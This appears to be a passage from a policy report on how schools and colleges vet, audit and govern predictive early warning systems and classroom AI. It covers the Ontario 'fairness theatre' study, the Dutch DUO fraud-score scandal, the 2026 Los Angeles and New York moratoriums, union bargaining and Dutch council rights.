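Outcomes named in advance deserve more weight, because a study that measures many outcomes will probably find a difference somewhere by chance. But both trials found less chronic absence, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Chronic absence can also fall while average attendance barely changes. In a school year of 180 days, a student who misses 17 days instead of 18 is no longer chronically absent.

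Mac Iver and colleagues think the comparison schools had already adopted similar practices from published research, which would have left little difference to measure. Their trial is therefore weak evidence against early warning teams in general, but it suggests a school with a working team may gain little from paying for a facilitator. Neither trial compared staff who followed a set process with staff who decided freely.

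Even a team with a process has to choose whom to help first. CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024), a policy brief from Indiana University, describes a study which found that absence warnings may not be enough to reach disadvantaged students. The researcher, Canbolat, told Education Week that schools with many chronically absent students may have concentrated on the most absent and left milder cases to get worse. Marcia Davis, who worked on the 41-school trial, called this approach common but less effective. Staff often already know the students with several flags, so they learn the most from flags on students whose troubles are just beginning.

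### Lumilo, a classroom tool designed with teachers

Lumilo is a pair of smart glasses for teachers whose students use AI tutoring software. The software gives each student maths problems and hints, and the glasses show icons above students' heads. A red question mark, for example, means the student probably won't master some skills without more help than the software can give.

In *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity*, Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2019) describe how teachers took part in the design from the start. The researchers first asked five middle-school maths teachers what superpowers they would like to have in class. All five wanted to see students' thought processes. They gave lower priority to knowing whether a student had really mastered something, which tutoring software usually estimates, because they found such estimates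 harder to act on.

Later, teachers wore prototypes in rooms where the computers replayed real students' past work. They acted out what they would do, and a researcher changed the software's settings at their request. Teachers could see what a setting did without risk to any student. A school could use the same method to let staff try out a cut-off.

According to Holstein and Aleven (2021), in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, the researchers based Lumilo's design on both teachers' requests and four pilots with 14 teachers and 304 students. They recorded which students teachers spent time with and adjusted the design to direct teachers' attention where it seemed to help most. In one class, Lumilo suggested that a seventh-grader was off task. The teacher knew this was out of character, asked how the student was feeling, learned that the student had just been through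 a break-up, and offered a day off maths.

The main experiment involved 343 students in 18 classes, taught by eight teachers. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher's classes among three conditions:

- The teacher had no glasses.
- The teacher had glasses that could display any student's screen from a distance, but no icons or analysis.
- The teacher had the full version of Lumilo.

Students took a 15-minute test on linear equations, worked with the tutoring software for two lessons and took another test. The analysis left out 57 students who missed a day.

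Students learned more with the full version than in either of the other conditions. The glasses alone produced part of the gain over ordinary teaching, and the analytics added to it. Teachers with the full version spent much more time with students who had scored low on the first test, and those students improved more than similar students in the other classes. Lumilo had no effect on students who started with high scores, so the gap between the two groups narrowed. Visits averaged only about 24 seconds. All the teachers had at least five years' experience, and the study covered one topic over two lessons, so it provides little evidence about newer teachers or lasting effects.

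Comparing the three conditions isolates the effect of the analytics from that of wearing the glasses, but it can't isolate the effect of co-design, because no class used analytics designed without teachers. Holstein and Aleven recommend involving practitioners throughout, and the design work supports this with good reasons, such as teachers' preference for seeing students' reasoning. But the learning gain shows only that this tool worked, and a tool designed by engineers alone might have worked too.

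More recent research found that information alone may not lead teachers to spread their attention evenly. For *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (2026), Jin, Borchers and colleagues interviewed nine maths teachers and analysed records from 339 students who used tutoring software in 14 classes. A dashboard showed teachers which students were struggling or idle. Even after accounting for this, teachers were more likely to help students they had helped before, according to a press release on AlphaGalileo, *Teachers Tend to Help the Same Kids Repeatedly*. Those students may have had needs that the software missed, or quieter classmates may have lost out. The grant that funded the study also pays for new smart glasses for teachers, in a project that runs to June 2027, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student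 Learning* (2024).

### When staff override a score

When staff know something the model doesn't, that knowledge helps only if they use it well. *Discretion in the Loop* cites research showing that people often misjudge when to defer to an algorithm and when to overrule it. Some stop trusting a tool after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than they are, while others give its advice more weight than they would give a person's. An adviser who remembers one false alarm might ignore a good list of flagged students, while a new colleague might assume that every student on it was flagged correctly.

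A score can also change what staff pay attention to. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes laboratory experiments in which risk scores changed how people weighed risk against other considerations. A college adviser might steer a flagged student away from a demanding course, even though the flag was only meant to prompt an offer of tutoring.

The clearest evidence on how overrides affect gaps between groups comes from outside education, and it is mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff use a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. Their judgement narrowed the gap between Black and White children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a low-risk score when the defendant was Black, and their discretion widened racial gaps in pretrial detention.

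Research on college advisers has so far shown more about how they use discretion than about its effect on such gaps. A college cannot assume that its advisers will resemble the child-welfare staff rather than the judges. It could check by recording each override with a reason and comparing how often advisers add or remove flags in each group.

### What a flag can do to a student

Andalibi, Pyle and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptualizing Algorithmic Stigmatization*, offer a theory of how predictions can stigmatise people, with risk prediction in higher education as one of their cases. Its elements include labelling, stereotyping, separation and discrimination. For example, a college might label a student "at risk", an adviser might take the label to mean weak ability, and the college might then put the student in a separate programme or discourage an ambitious choice of degree. This can happen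 without anyone intending harm. The theory explains how a label could hurt a student, but not how often this happens.

Labels may do the most harm to groups that already face low expectations. *Quantifying the effects of the 'at-risk' label*, a dissertation, argues that labeling Black, Hispanic, low-income and first-generation students this way may reduce their motivation and widen the graduation gaps that colleges are trying to close. Direct evidence from early warning systems in use is scarce. For instance, the estimated effect of Wisconsin's red label on graduation was too imprecise to rule out either a benefit or slight harm.

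How a college tells students they have been flagged as at risk may matter as much as the flag itself. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Analytics for Early Identification of At-Risk Students and Feedback Intervention*, sent flagged undergraduates emails that experts had written to strengthen the relationship between student and instructor. Within two weeks, more than 30% of these students visited learning activities they had not tried before, though some might have done so anyway. Those who answered a survey were generally satisfied, and 60% wanted such emails more than twice a semester. But only about 9% of the flagged students answered, and those who felt insulted may well have deleted the survey. Testing drafts on students first would be an easy way to find out whether the messages insult them.

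### Why a reviewer cannot replace an agreed criterion

Colleges sometimes respond to concerns about fairness by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. But that person sees one student at a time, and a gap between groups becomes visible only when someone totals the decisions for each group.

At the hypothetical college with evening and day students, the system flags 80% of future dropouts in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. "Future dropouts" here are students who would leave without help. Suppose the advisers keep office hours, which makes day students easier to meet, and also help a couple of students whom the system missed.

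| | Evening students | Day students |
|---|---|---|
| Future dropouts | 40 | 10 |
| Flagged by the system | 32 | 8 |
| Flagged and helped | 16 | 6 |
| Missed by the system but helped anyway | 1 | 1 |
| Share of future dropouts helped | 42.5% | 70% |

In general, if t is the share of a group's future dropouts whom the system flags, h the share of those flagged who get help, and k the share of missed students whom staff help anyway, then

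share helped = t × h + (1 − t) × k

The system equalises only t. Staff determine h and k, so they can create a gap that an audit of the model would not find, or close one that the model created. Every adviser in the example could defend every decision. If the college had agreed that the share of future dropouts who get help may differ between groups by at most 10 percentage points, it would know that it had missed that target, and it might add evening appointments.

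Without such a criterion, it is also hard to tell whether an override improves anything. Someone who wants equal rates would see the narrower gap in Allegheny County as an improvement, but someone who cares most about missed cases would want to know which children staff had screened out. Advisers can disagree in the same way, as students and faculty did about errors in admissions. If each adviser applies a private standard, a student's chance of getting help will depend on which adviser they have.

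Indiana University Indianapolis combines staff judgement with a numerical test. Its advisers helped to develop the models, receive updated lists every two weeks and do not assume that a student without a flag is fine. Before using a model, analysts compare its true positive rates between demographic groups and correct the model if the gap passes a threshold. Fiorini and colleagues describe the true positive rate as how often the model correctly predicts "positive outcomes". If that means success in college, the test would equalise how often successful students are wrongly flagged, but could leave a gap in how often struggling students are missed. They do not give the threshold or mention any role for students in setting it. The test also covers only the model, so it would not detect a gap like the one between the evening and day students, which arises after the flags reach the advisers.

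## Vendor-owned systems and checks from outside

Indiana University Indianapolis can correct its models when the gap between groups grows too large, because its own staff helped develop them. Colleges more often buy their early warning systems, and the contract limits what anyone on campus, including a committee of students and staff, can check or change.

### What a buyer can see and change

McConvey and colleagues describe two ways that colleges buy models. Some buy a finished product, such as EAB's Navigate360, and take no part in building the model. Others pay for a platform, such as DataRobot, that automatically selects and trains a model. Data scientists at the Ontario college in *Fairness Theatre* used the second kind and saw little of how it worked. They could not adjust the algorithms it selected, and could try to improve the model only by adding more data.

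In both cases the college can work only with the records that go into the system and the scores that come out, so it cannot use many reasonable criteria.

| Criterion a committee might set | What the college can do |
|---|---|
| Flag the same share of each group | Set a different cut-off for each group, if the law allows it |
| Miss the same share of each group's future dropouts | Measure the gap once it knows who left, and move the cut-offs |
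| Ignore whether a student has a job | Withhold that record, but not find out whether other records stand in for it |
| Give attendance more weight than family background | Nothing, because the vendor's model sets the weights |
| Give two students the same score if they differ only in sex | Nothing, unless the vendor lets it submit altered records |
| Predict failing a course instead of leaving college | Nothing, because the vendor defines the outcome |

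People without technical training often choose criteria like those in the lower half of this table, as they did in the credit-rating studies. A college that asks its students for criteria after signing a contract may have to reject much of what they propose.

### Six adjustments tested in Ontario

Researchers often recommend that buyers adjust a model's scores or flags, since this requires no access to the model. McConvey and colleagues tested six such adjustments on the records of 97,599 domestic and 70,951 international students entering the Ontario college. The model predicted success from 46 items known at enrolment, such as school grades, age and part of the postal code. Success meant completing the programme within the permitted time, so a student who transferred elsewhere counted as unsuccessful.

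The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's system, so they trained a model of the same general type. They treated this model as if a vendor owned it, making adjustments without inspecting or retraining it. They tuned the adjustments on a quarter of the records and measured the results on another quarter, which covered 42,138 students.

With the paper's error terms converted into false alarms and missed students, the results before any adjustment were as follows.

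| Group | Flagged | False alarms, as a share of successful students | Missed, as a share of unsuccessful students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 24% | 8% | 44% |
| International | 8% | 2% | 56% |
| Women | 12% | 3% | 56% |
| Men | 23% | 7% | 41% |
| Gender unknown | 55% | 33% | 29% |
| Under 25 | 21% | 6% | 43% |
| 25 to 35 | 9% | 2% | 62% |
| Over 35 | 9% | 3% | 67% |

The model ranked students fairly well. Given one successful and one unsuccessful student, it rated the unsuccessful one as the higher risk 86% of the time. But it missed two-thirds of the unsuccessful students over 35. The "gender unknown" group, which combines non-binary students with those whose gender the college had not recorded, had only 42 members in the test, so its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 57%.

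Each adjustment deals with one characteristic. The next table shows the results for domestic and international students, with false alarms first and missed students second.

| Adjustment | How it works | Domestic | International | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8% / 44% | 2% / 56% | |
| GetFair | Searches for a better single cut-off for everyone | 5% / 50% | 2% / 56% | 942 |
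| Decoupled classifiers | Rescales the scores separately for each group | 8% / 44% | 2% / 56% | 0 |
| Reject option | Removes flags from borderline students in a "deprived" group and flags borderline students in the others | 12% / 38% | 2% / 58% | 1,141 |
| Modification with bias scores | Reverses predictions that seem closely tied to group membership | 8% / 44% | 2% / 55% | 76 |
| Bias mitigation | Estimates how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and corrects some predictions in an "unprivileged" group | 8% / 44% | 1% / 77% | 706 |
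| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Gives each group a cut-off meant to flag half its members | 37% / 16% | 50% / 9% | 15,485 |

Decoupled classifiers changed no predictions here, and only 23 when the researchers applied them to age. Group-balanced conformal prediction found most of the students who needed help, but only by flagging more than half of all students. At that rate, each adviser at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. Before adjustment, flag rates for the larger groups ranged from about 8% to 25%, which the researchers consider manageable.

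Modification with bias scores cut the gap in false alarms between men and women from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, but it did so by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of unsuccessful women it missed rose from 56% to 84%, and of unsuccessful men from 41% to 73%. McConvey and colleagues call this fairness theatre, the term behind the paper's title, because the measure on the dashboard improves while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. Measuring the gap in missed students would not have exposed the problem either, because that gap also narrowed, from 15.5 points to 10.3. A committee therefore needs to limit the total number of missed students as well as the gap between groups.

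### Why two adjustments favoured the group already ahead

The reject option and bias mitigation both have to identify a disadvantaged group, and the researchers programmed them to pick the smallest one. When they compared domestic and international students, that was the international group, even though the model already predicted success for 92% of international students and only 76% of domestic students. The reject option widened that gap from 16 points to 21. Bias mitigation removed the flags of 706 international students and didn't change any domestic student's prediction.

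International students were ahead only in the sense that the model predicted success for more of them. It was already more likely to miss struggling international students than struggling domestic ones, and bias mitigation made this much worse. The published rates imply that about four in five of the 706 students who lost their flags were unsuccessful. If flagged students receive tutoring, the adjustment harmed the group it was supposed to help.

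The researchers then reran both methods, this time treating the group with the most flags as disadvantaged. Bias mitigation changed no predictions, because it assumes that the group to be corrected is a minority. The reject option nearly equalised both kinds of error. False alarm rates were 5% for domestic students and 4% for international students. The model missed 46% of struggling international students and 50% of struggling domestic students, up from 44% of the domestic group before the adjustment.

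This result is better than the paper's general pessimism about such adjustments would suggest, and the adjustment required no access to the model. Someone did have to decide which group was disadvantaged, and students and advisers have useful knowledge about that. McConvey and colleagues also recommend student advisory boards with authority over fairness criteria, but they did not test one.

The study covers one college and uses a stand-in model. The researchers had no figures on the vendor system's predictions, so they could not check how closely their model resembled it, and the exact percentages may not match those of any commercial product. They adapted several of the published methods, and defining disadvantage by group size was partly their own choice. They had no data on race or disability and did not observe how advisers or students responded to the changed flags. They also did not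 try to make the model itself fairer, so the study cannot show how much of each gap a cooperative vendor could have removed.

### What to demand before signing

A college has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*, most US school districts buy AI through processes designed for conventional software, which rarely require a structured review of training data or of performance by demographic group. A buyer that wants to apply its own criteria could make three demands.

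Graduation results take years to arrive, so a college could ask each bidder to run its model on the records of former students and report false alarms and missed students for every group large enough to measure. The college should insist on seeing both error rates. If the Ontario college had allowed a gap of at most 10 points between any two of the larger groups, the model would have passed on false alarms, where the widest gap was 6 points, but failed on missed students by residency, gender and age. The gap in missed students between the youngest and oldest students was 24 points.

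A contract can also give access to an independent auditor, who would need a list of the records the model uses, a description of the students it was trained on, and permission to submit altered records. With that access, the college could test rules about how the model works, including counterfactual fairness. But McConvey and colleagues caution that a contractual right to audit often achieves little, because the systems are complex and vendors may not cooperate. A single college also has little leverage over a large company, though colleges that buy jointly might have more.

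The college also needs a remedy if the system fails. McConvey and colleagues suggest contractual penalties when gaps exceed an agreed limit, and a right to have the model retrained when circumstances change. A right to end the contract would give the vendor a stronger reason to fix the problem, especially if the college can take its records and past scores with it. Another option is to tie payment to student outcomes, which *Preparing Our Schools*, from the US education policy group ExcelinEd, would accept as a way for companies to meet its evidence requirement. But if payment depends only on average outcomes, a vendor could earn it while its system continued to miss students in one group more often than others.

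Staff and families can ask for much of this information themselves. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026), a union campaign toolkit, includes sample information requests for schools and colleges.

### A model policy for tools that students use

The Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy* is meant to turn such demands into a standard procedure. The centre wrote it with Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, and the Critical Internet Studies Institute, and consulted teachers' unions, civil liberties campaigners and community groups. Wintersmith and Rath (2026) covered it on 30 November in *New sample policy aims to shape rules for AI use in schools*. A school district that adopted the policy would require independent evidence that a product meets standards for safety, privacy and effectiveness before students could use it.

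The policy covers any AI tool a district considers for student use, not just generative AI. It follows Fairplay's *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026), which would pause students' use of generative products for five years, with two exceptions. The newer policy is meant to set long-term standards once such a pause ends.

Early warning systems are usually tools for staff. Students supply the data and are affected by the results, but they may never open the software, so a vetting rule for student-facing products could easily omit these systems. ExcelinEd's *2026 AI Guardrails Model Policy* (2026) also focuses on student-facing tools, defining a student as someone under 18 "who interacts with" an AI educational tool. A district that wants to vet risk scores should therefore extend its rule to any system that makes predictions about students, whoever uses it. Under the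 State of Oklahoma's broader model policy, districts must rate every AI tool they adopt as low, medium or high risk.

The Parabola Center also suggests questions that families can ask a district now, including whether the public can read vendor contracts, what vetting process already exists, and why the district accepts lower standards, if it does. These questions work equally well for early warning systems. Student Defense (2026), a US legal advocacy group, published a "Student AI Bill of Rights" in April and called on colleges to adopt it.

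### What young people and teachers found

People can also test a product without a contract if they can use it themselves. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran two-hour workshops with 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17. They asked the teenagers to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and Google's search suggestions by getting each to produce something wrong, objectionable or potentially harmful. After a 15-minute lesson on bias, the teenagers tried again. They then used a prototype tool to compare images from paired prompts and wrote reports on the harm they saw.

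The teenagers all found problems, and the researchers agreed with all 32 log entries that they had marked as successes. The teenagers' hobbies helped them spot errors. A girl who crocheted noticed that a generated garment had no recognisable stitches, and another spotted the wrong species of shark. After the lesson, the share of inputs about identity, such as race, gender or occupation, rose from 11% to 48%, and the share of identified problems that involved harmful bias rose from 35% to 70%.

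The lesson used examples about race and gender, and the study had no comparison group, so the teenagers may have just followed the examples. Most were girls with some computing experience, recruited partly through science programmes. The study is good evidence that teenagers can find faults, but it doesn't show that anyone will fix them. Most of their suggestions involved sending reports to the companies that made the systems, though one participant predicted that companies would ignore them because they "just want money".

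Teachers in Hawaiʻi were concerned more specifically about Hawaiian language and culture, which the state's public schools must teach and generative AI often gets wrong. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports on four one-hour workshops held in March 2025 with 22 educators at two elementary schools on Oʻahu. Fifteen of the educators already used AI in their teaching, and half of the 22 had encountered biased results. The researchers showed them sample outputs, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples and a simulated Captain Cook who presented his voyages to Hawaiʻi as feats of navigation. The educators then sketched tools for catching such problems.

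They described five kinds of misrepresentation: false information, superficial references to Hawaiian culture, a Western view of history, too little diversity, and a portrayal of Hawaiian culture as belonging to the past. They proposed tools to trace sources, show whose perspectives an answer includes or omits, and flag problems for students to discuss. Beyond an ordinary citation, some wanted to know who had taught the author, because Hawaiian stories and proverbs vary with the teacher who passes them on.

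Many of the educators found the pineapple puzzle offensive because of the fruit's link to colonisation, but some saw no bias in it. An audit's result can therefore depend on who takes part. The educators also disagreed about who should run an auditing tool. One workshop favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide. Zhao and colleagues combined the educators' ideas into a design, but did not test a working tool in classrooms.

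Both studies mostly examined generative tools, which anyone can prompt repeatedly. Students cannot normally do this with an early warning system, but a contract could require the vendor to give a student panel a test version. The teenagers saw paired prompts such as "boy with a bow" and "girl with a bow". A panel could run a similar test by entering two invented students, identical except that one has a job, and comparing their scores.

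Tests like these would not show whether a system misses more students in one group than in another. That requires results for whole groups, which the institution holds.

### An outside check with consequences

In the Netherlands, outside investigators did get such records. DUO, the government agency that pays student grants, used a risk score from 2012 to 2023 to help choose which students to check for fraud. Students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and inspectors visited some addresses to see whether the students lived there. The score was higher for students who were younger, took vocational courses or lived close to their parents.

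The criteria did not include ethnic origin. But in June 2023 Dutch journalists contacted lawyers for accused students and reported that nearly all the students those lawyers represented had a migration background. DUO stopped using the score. An inquiry by the accounting firm PwC found indirect discrimination, and in March 2024 the education minister apologised on behalf of the government.

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, carried out a separate bias audit with DUO's cooperation, covering more than 250,000 students. DUO did not hold data on students' origins, so the auditors used figures from the national statistics office. They found that students with a non-European migration background were more likely than students of Dutch origin to receive a high risk score. In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

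DUO owned its scoring method, so no vendor could refuse the auditors access, and the government had the power to pay compensation. A college that buys its system would need a contract that guarantees auditors access. The Dutch students' case also depended on lawyers and journalists noticing a pattern across many separate accusations, and by then the score had been in use for 11 years.

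## Legal and institutional powers to decide

Students and families rarely have the authority to refuse a contract or to require that it give an auditor access. They can gain some of that authority through public bodies, unions and courts, each of which can block only some decisions.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can block | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected school board | Members chosen by local voters | Contracts, policies, whole types of software | The inside of a vendor's model, or a state's own system |
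| Advisory committee | Students, families, staff and experts, usually picked by officials | Nothing | Any decision officials prefer to keep |
| Council with a right of consent | Elected students and staff, or parents in schools | Plans and rules that the law lists | Decisions missing from the list |
| Union | Representatives of employees | Changes that breach the staff contract | Rules that affect only students |
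| Court | Judges | Unlawful systems | Lawful rules that students consider unfair |

The American disputes of 2026 mainly concerned generative tools that students use themselves, such as chatbots and AI tutors. Families and staff got these tools stopped in the country's two largest school districts, but neither district set a fairness criterion for predictions about students.

### Los Angeles: a restriction nobody voted for

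In April 2026 the elected Los Angeles school board voted unanimously to limit screen time, according to *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026). In June it adopted the limits and set up a committee to recommend rules on generative AI, which the full board would have to approve. Three of the seven board members sit on the committee. Up to ten members of the public may speak on each item put to a vote, for two minutes each, according to LAUSD's *Generative AI Ad Hoc Committee* (2026).

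At its first meeting, on 2 September, the committee learned that the district had already blocked generative AI on school devices. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) put the number of students affected at 378,000. Before the block, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reported that senior administrators had imposed the block on their own authority, in the spirit of the June vote. The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, had thought the old policy was still in force but broadly agreed with the change. Another member, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the change but voiced "some discomfort" that the board had not authorised it.

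Parents who had come to demand a moratorium got what they wanted and rewrote their speeches at the podium to thank the district. However, administrators who can impose a restriction without a vote may also be able to lift it without one, unless the board intervenes. The committee is due to meet until April 2027. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Will AI be banned in LAUSD classrooms?* (2026), the district has yet to decide when to introduce AI, how to tell whether it improves learning, and what families should know about its use. A committee could ask the same questions about risk scores, but they are not this committee's subject.

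The district's power is also limited to its own devices and accounts. In November, Google announced that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI, and the district said it was reviewing the announcement (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*). A school board can reject a supplier's terms, but it may then lose a service that its schools depend on.

Voters can also raise the question when they elect a school board. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that school board candidates in Chicago lined up to sign a pledge for a three-year moratorium on generative AI. Elections are poorly suited to settling details, though, because a vote for a candidate based on a moratorium doesn't show where the voter would set a cut-off.

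### New York: a policy reversed in six months

The mayor controls New York City's schools, so campaigners there concentrated on him. In March 2026 the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, issued draft guidance that sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green categories. It barred staff from using AI to decide grades, discipline or special education plans. Most student uses were yellow, which left the decision to teachers.

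The department had consulted a few parents through a working group, but they evidently could not speak for the rest, many of whom were dissatisfied. Thomas Sheppard, who chaired the parent engagement subcommittee of the data privacy working group, said he was pleased that the department had "partnered with parents and communities" (New York City Department of Education, 2026). Campaigners delivered a petition with more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall, as Bamberger reported in *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*, and 29 of the 51 city council members called for an immediate pause. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that by June Samuels had conceded that the draft "missed the mark".

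*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) sets out the policy that replaced the draft. For the 2026–27 school year, nearly 600,000 students in eighth grade and below may not use generative AI in school, with exceptions for students with disabilities and English learners, among others. Up to 50,000 high school students may try five vetted tools. The city also said it would discontinue more than 38 programs or switch off their AI features.

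The rule in the policy that comes closest to covering prediction bars teachers from using AI to grade work or to decide who is promoted or graduates, as Gould (2026) reported in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*. The city also promised to review every technology tool in its schools, but its published review standards do not include comparing errors between groups. In *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, written for the civic technology group BetaNYC, Hidalgo (2026) objects that the public still cannot hold the city's school admissions systems to account. The petition had gone further than the policy by also asking for a pause on "student data-mining AI products" (Haimson, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*).

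A separate body, the Panel for Educational Policy, votes on the school system's contracts. The mayor appoints most of its voting members, parent leaders elect some of the others, and two students take part without a vote. The panel turned down AI contracts in October 2025 after parents, a teacher and a student spoke against them, according to the campaigners' blog NYC Public School Parents (2025). Shortly before the 2026–27 school year, it rejected a $1.65 million technology deal amid doubts about privacy and AI spending. Chalkbeat reported that officials said the deal included no AI tools and warned that rejecting it could disrupt a student enrolment centre that takes more than 1,000 calls a day.

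New York City's education panel can veto contracts, but it can't use that power to rewrite a model, and it doesn't always use it on families' behalf. In March 2025 it held up a $517 million network contract after a losing bidder asked for a delay, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education panel holds up $517 million in IT spending* (2025). In April 2026 more than 100 people spoke at a panel meeting, where calls for a moratorium dominated, but the panel still approved contested technology contracts that night. Its chair said members had received no briefings on AI research, according to a Chalkbeat report reposted by Spill.

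For the longer term, the city has created a Technology in Schools Coalition of students, educators, parents, union partners and others. The coalition will assess the moratorium and publish recommendations, but it will not share the power to decide. Under California's *SB 1288*, a similar state-level working group had to draft a model AI policy by July 2026 and must report to the legislature by January 2027.

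### For and against a moratorium

New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that the burden of proof lies with the companies. He said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by businesses that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). Chancellor Samuels added that children learn by struggling with hard problems, and that a tool that supplies answers takes that struggle away.

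Some opponents think a ban leaves students unprepared. A fourth-grade teacher in Los Angeles told ABC7 that students need to learn to use devices responsibly because devices will be part of their lives. Others doubt that a ban can work, since generative AI is now part of ordinary software such as Canva and PowerPoint. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, called this "a lazy argument" in Education Week (2026). Los Angeles and New York had both blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, and New York reversed the decision within months.

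Axios cites studies in which AI tutors improved learning and others that linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. This mixed evidence gives some support to a temporary pause with trials, as in New York, and rather less to a permanent ban.

It is also unclear how many students wanted one. NYC Public School Parents (2026) reported that both student members of the New York panel spoke against expanding AI. But one of them said that many of her peers found AI helpful when they used it "intentionally", and she asked for clear guidelines. A parent-led campaign can win a rule that differs from the one students would have written.

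Mamdani's argument about proof applies at least as well to early warning systems, which have a longer record to examine. A board could refuse to flag students until it had seen how many in each group the system misses. Some public boards, such as Nevada's State Board of Education, already have authority over predictions.

### What unions can bargain for

A union can make its views binding by writing them into a contract. American labour law generally requires employers to negotiate over mandatory subjects, such as pay and hours, but lets them decline to discuss permissive ones. Unions and employers disagree about which category AI belongs in.

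The Massachusetts Teachers Association, which represents 117,000 educators, has published a toolkit with a sample demand to bargain and model contract language for teachers, school support staff, university faculty and other university employees. It also includes draft resolutions for school committees, as school boards are called in Massachusetts. In a flyer reproduced in the toolkit, the Somerville Educators' Union asserts that AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining but cites no ruling to that effect.

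The Somerville flyer describes predictive AI, generative AI and agentic AI, which takes steps towards a goal on its own. It also lists algorithmic discrimination among the dangers. Yet the union demands a pause only on generative and agentic AI, so a district could accept that demand in full and still use predictive AI to score students' risk of dropping out. The union separately wants all stakeholders to help select technology, and a policy requiring this could cover these early warning systems.

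The Professional Staff Union, one of the association's affiliates, drafted a narrower clause. In *Workload Proposal 5* (2024), it asked the University of Massachusetts not to use generative AI for work that the union's members would otherwise do. The proposal defines generative AI as AI that produces text, images or other data in response to requests in ordinary language. The clause would protect an adviser from replacement by a chatbot, but it would not affect the use of a predictive model that produces a list of names for the adviser.

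In *AI Is Changing Teaching, But Few Labor Contracts Reflect It*, Sparks (2025) found that only a handful of districts had begun to address AI in their contracts as of August 2025. Educators in St. Paul, Minnesota, have since won contract language meant to keep humans in control, drawing on clauses suggested by their national union, according to AFT's *Bargaining for the future*. Harvard University, by contrast, rejected its union's proposed language and may use AI "in its sole discretion", according to its *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The union may raise concerns in a joint committee, but only for discussion.

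For early warning systems, a union could most naturally bargain over the response to a flag, such as how many flagged students each adviser handles or whether an adviser may override a score without penalty. Such terms could also help students, but students' and advisers' interests can differ. A rule that staff must contact every flagged student within 48 hours might suit students but overload advisers, and students take no part in the bargaining.

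### A Dutch council with a veto, and its limits

Dutch law gives students something closer to co-decision. Under the Higher Education and Research Act, a university council is half elected staff and half elected students. Universities may instead have a works council for staff and a separate student council, as the University of Amsterdam does. The executive board needs council consent for certain decisions, including the institution's strategic plan, its system of quality assurance and its students' charter. If a council refuses, the board can take the dispute to a national committee, which may let the decision go ahead if the refusal was unreasonable or there are compelling reasons to proceed. Another law provides for school councils of staff, parents and older pupils.

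Students at the University of Amsterdam tested these rights in court in 2020. During the pandemic the university had introduced online proctoring, in which software monitors students through their webcams and computers while they sit exams at home. The central student council and other claimants argued mainly that the university had needed the council's consent, and that the monitoring violated students' privacy under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

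The Amsterdam district court rejected both claims in June 2020. It held that the student council had no legal right of consent over this way of supervising exams. On privacy, it held that the university could process the data without each student's permission, because teaching and examining were its public task and proctoring was necessary while students could not sit exams on campus. The Amsterdam court of appeal upheld the outcome in 2021.

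A right of consent therefore covers only the decisions on its list. If a university introduced risk scores for advisers to use, without changing any document on the list, its student council might have no veto over them either. The judges also considered only whether the university had acted lawfully, not whether proctoring was the best policy.

A student at another Amsterdam university, the Vrije Universiteit, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that proctoring software had trouble detecting her face because she is Black. In December 2022 the institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination, which left the university to disprove it. In October 2023 it concluded that the university had done so, but it faulted how the university had handled her complaint. The institute's opinions are not binding, but the complaint forced the university to produce data on how the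 software had worked for her.

### Seeing and correcting a record

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets parents inspect their child's education records, and the right passes to students when they turn 18 or enter college. A school has up to 45 days to comply with a request. Families can also ask the school to amend a record that is inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, they are entitled to a hearing, and if they lose, they can add a statement to the file.

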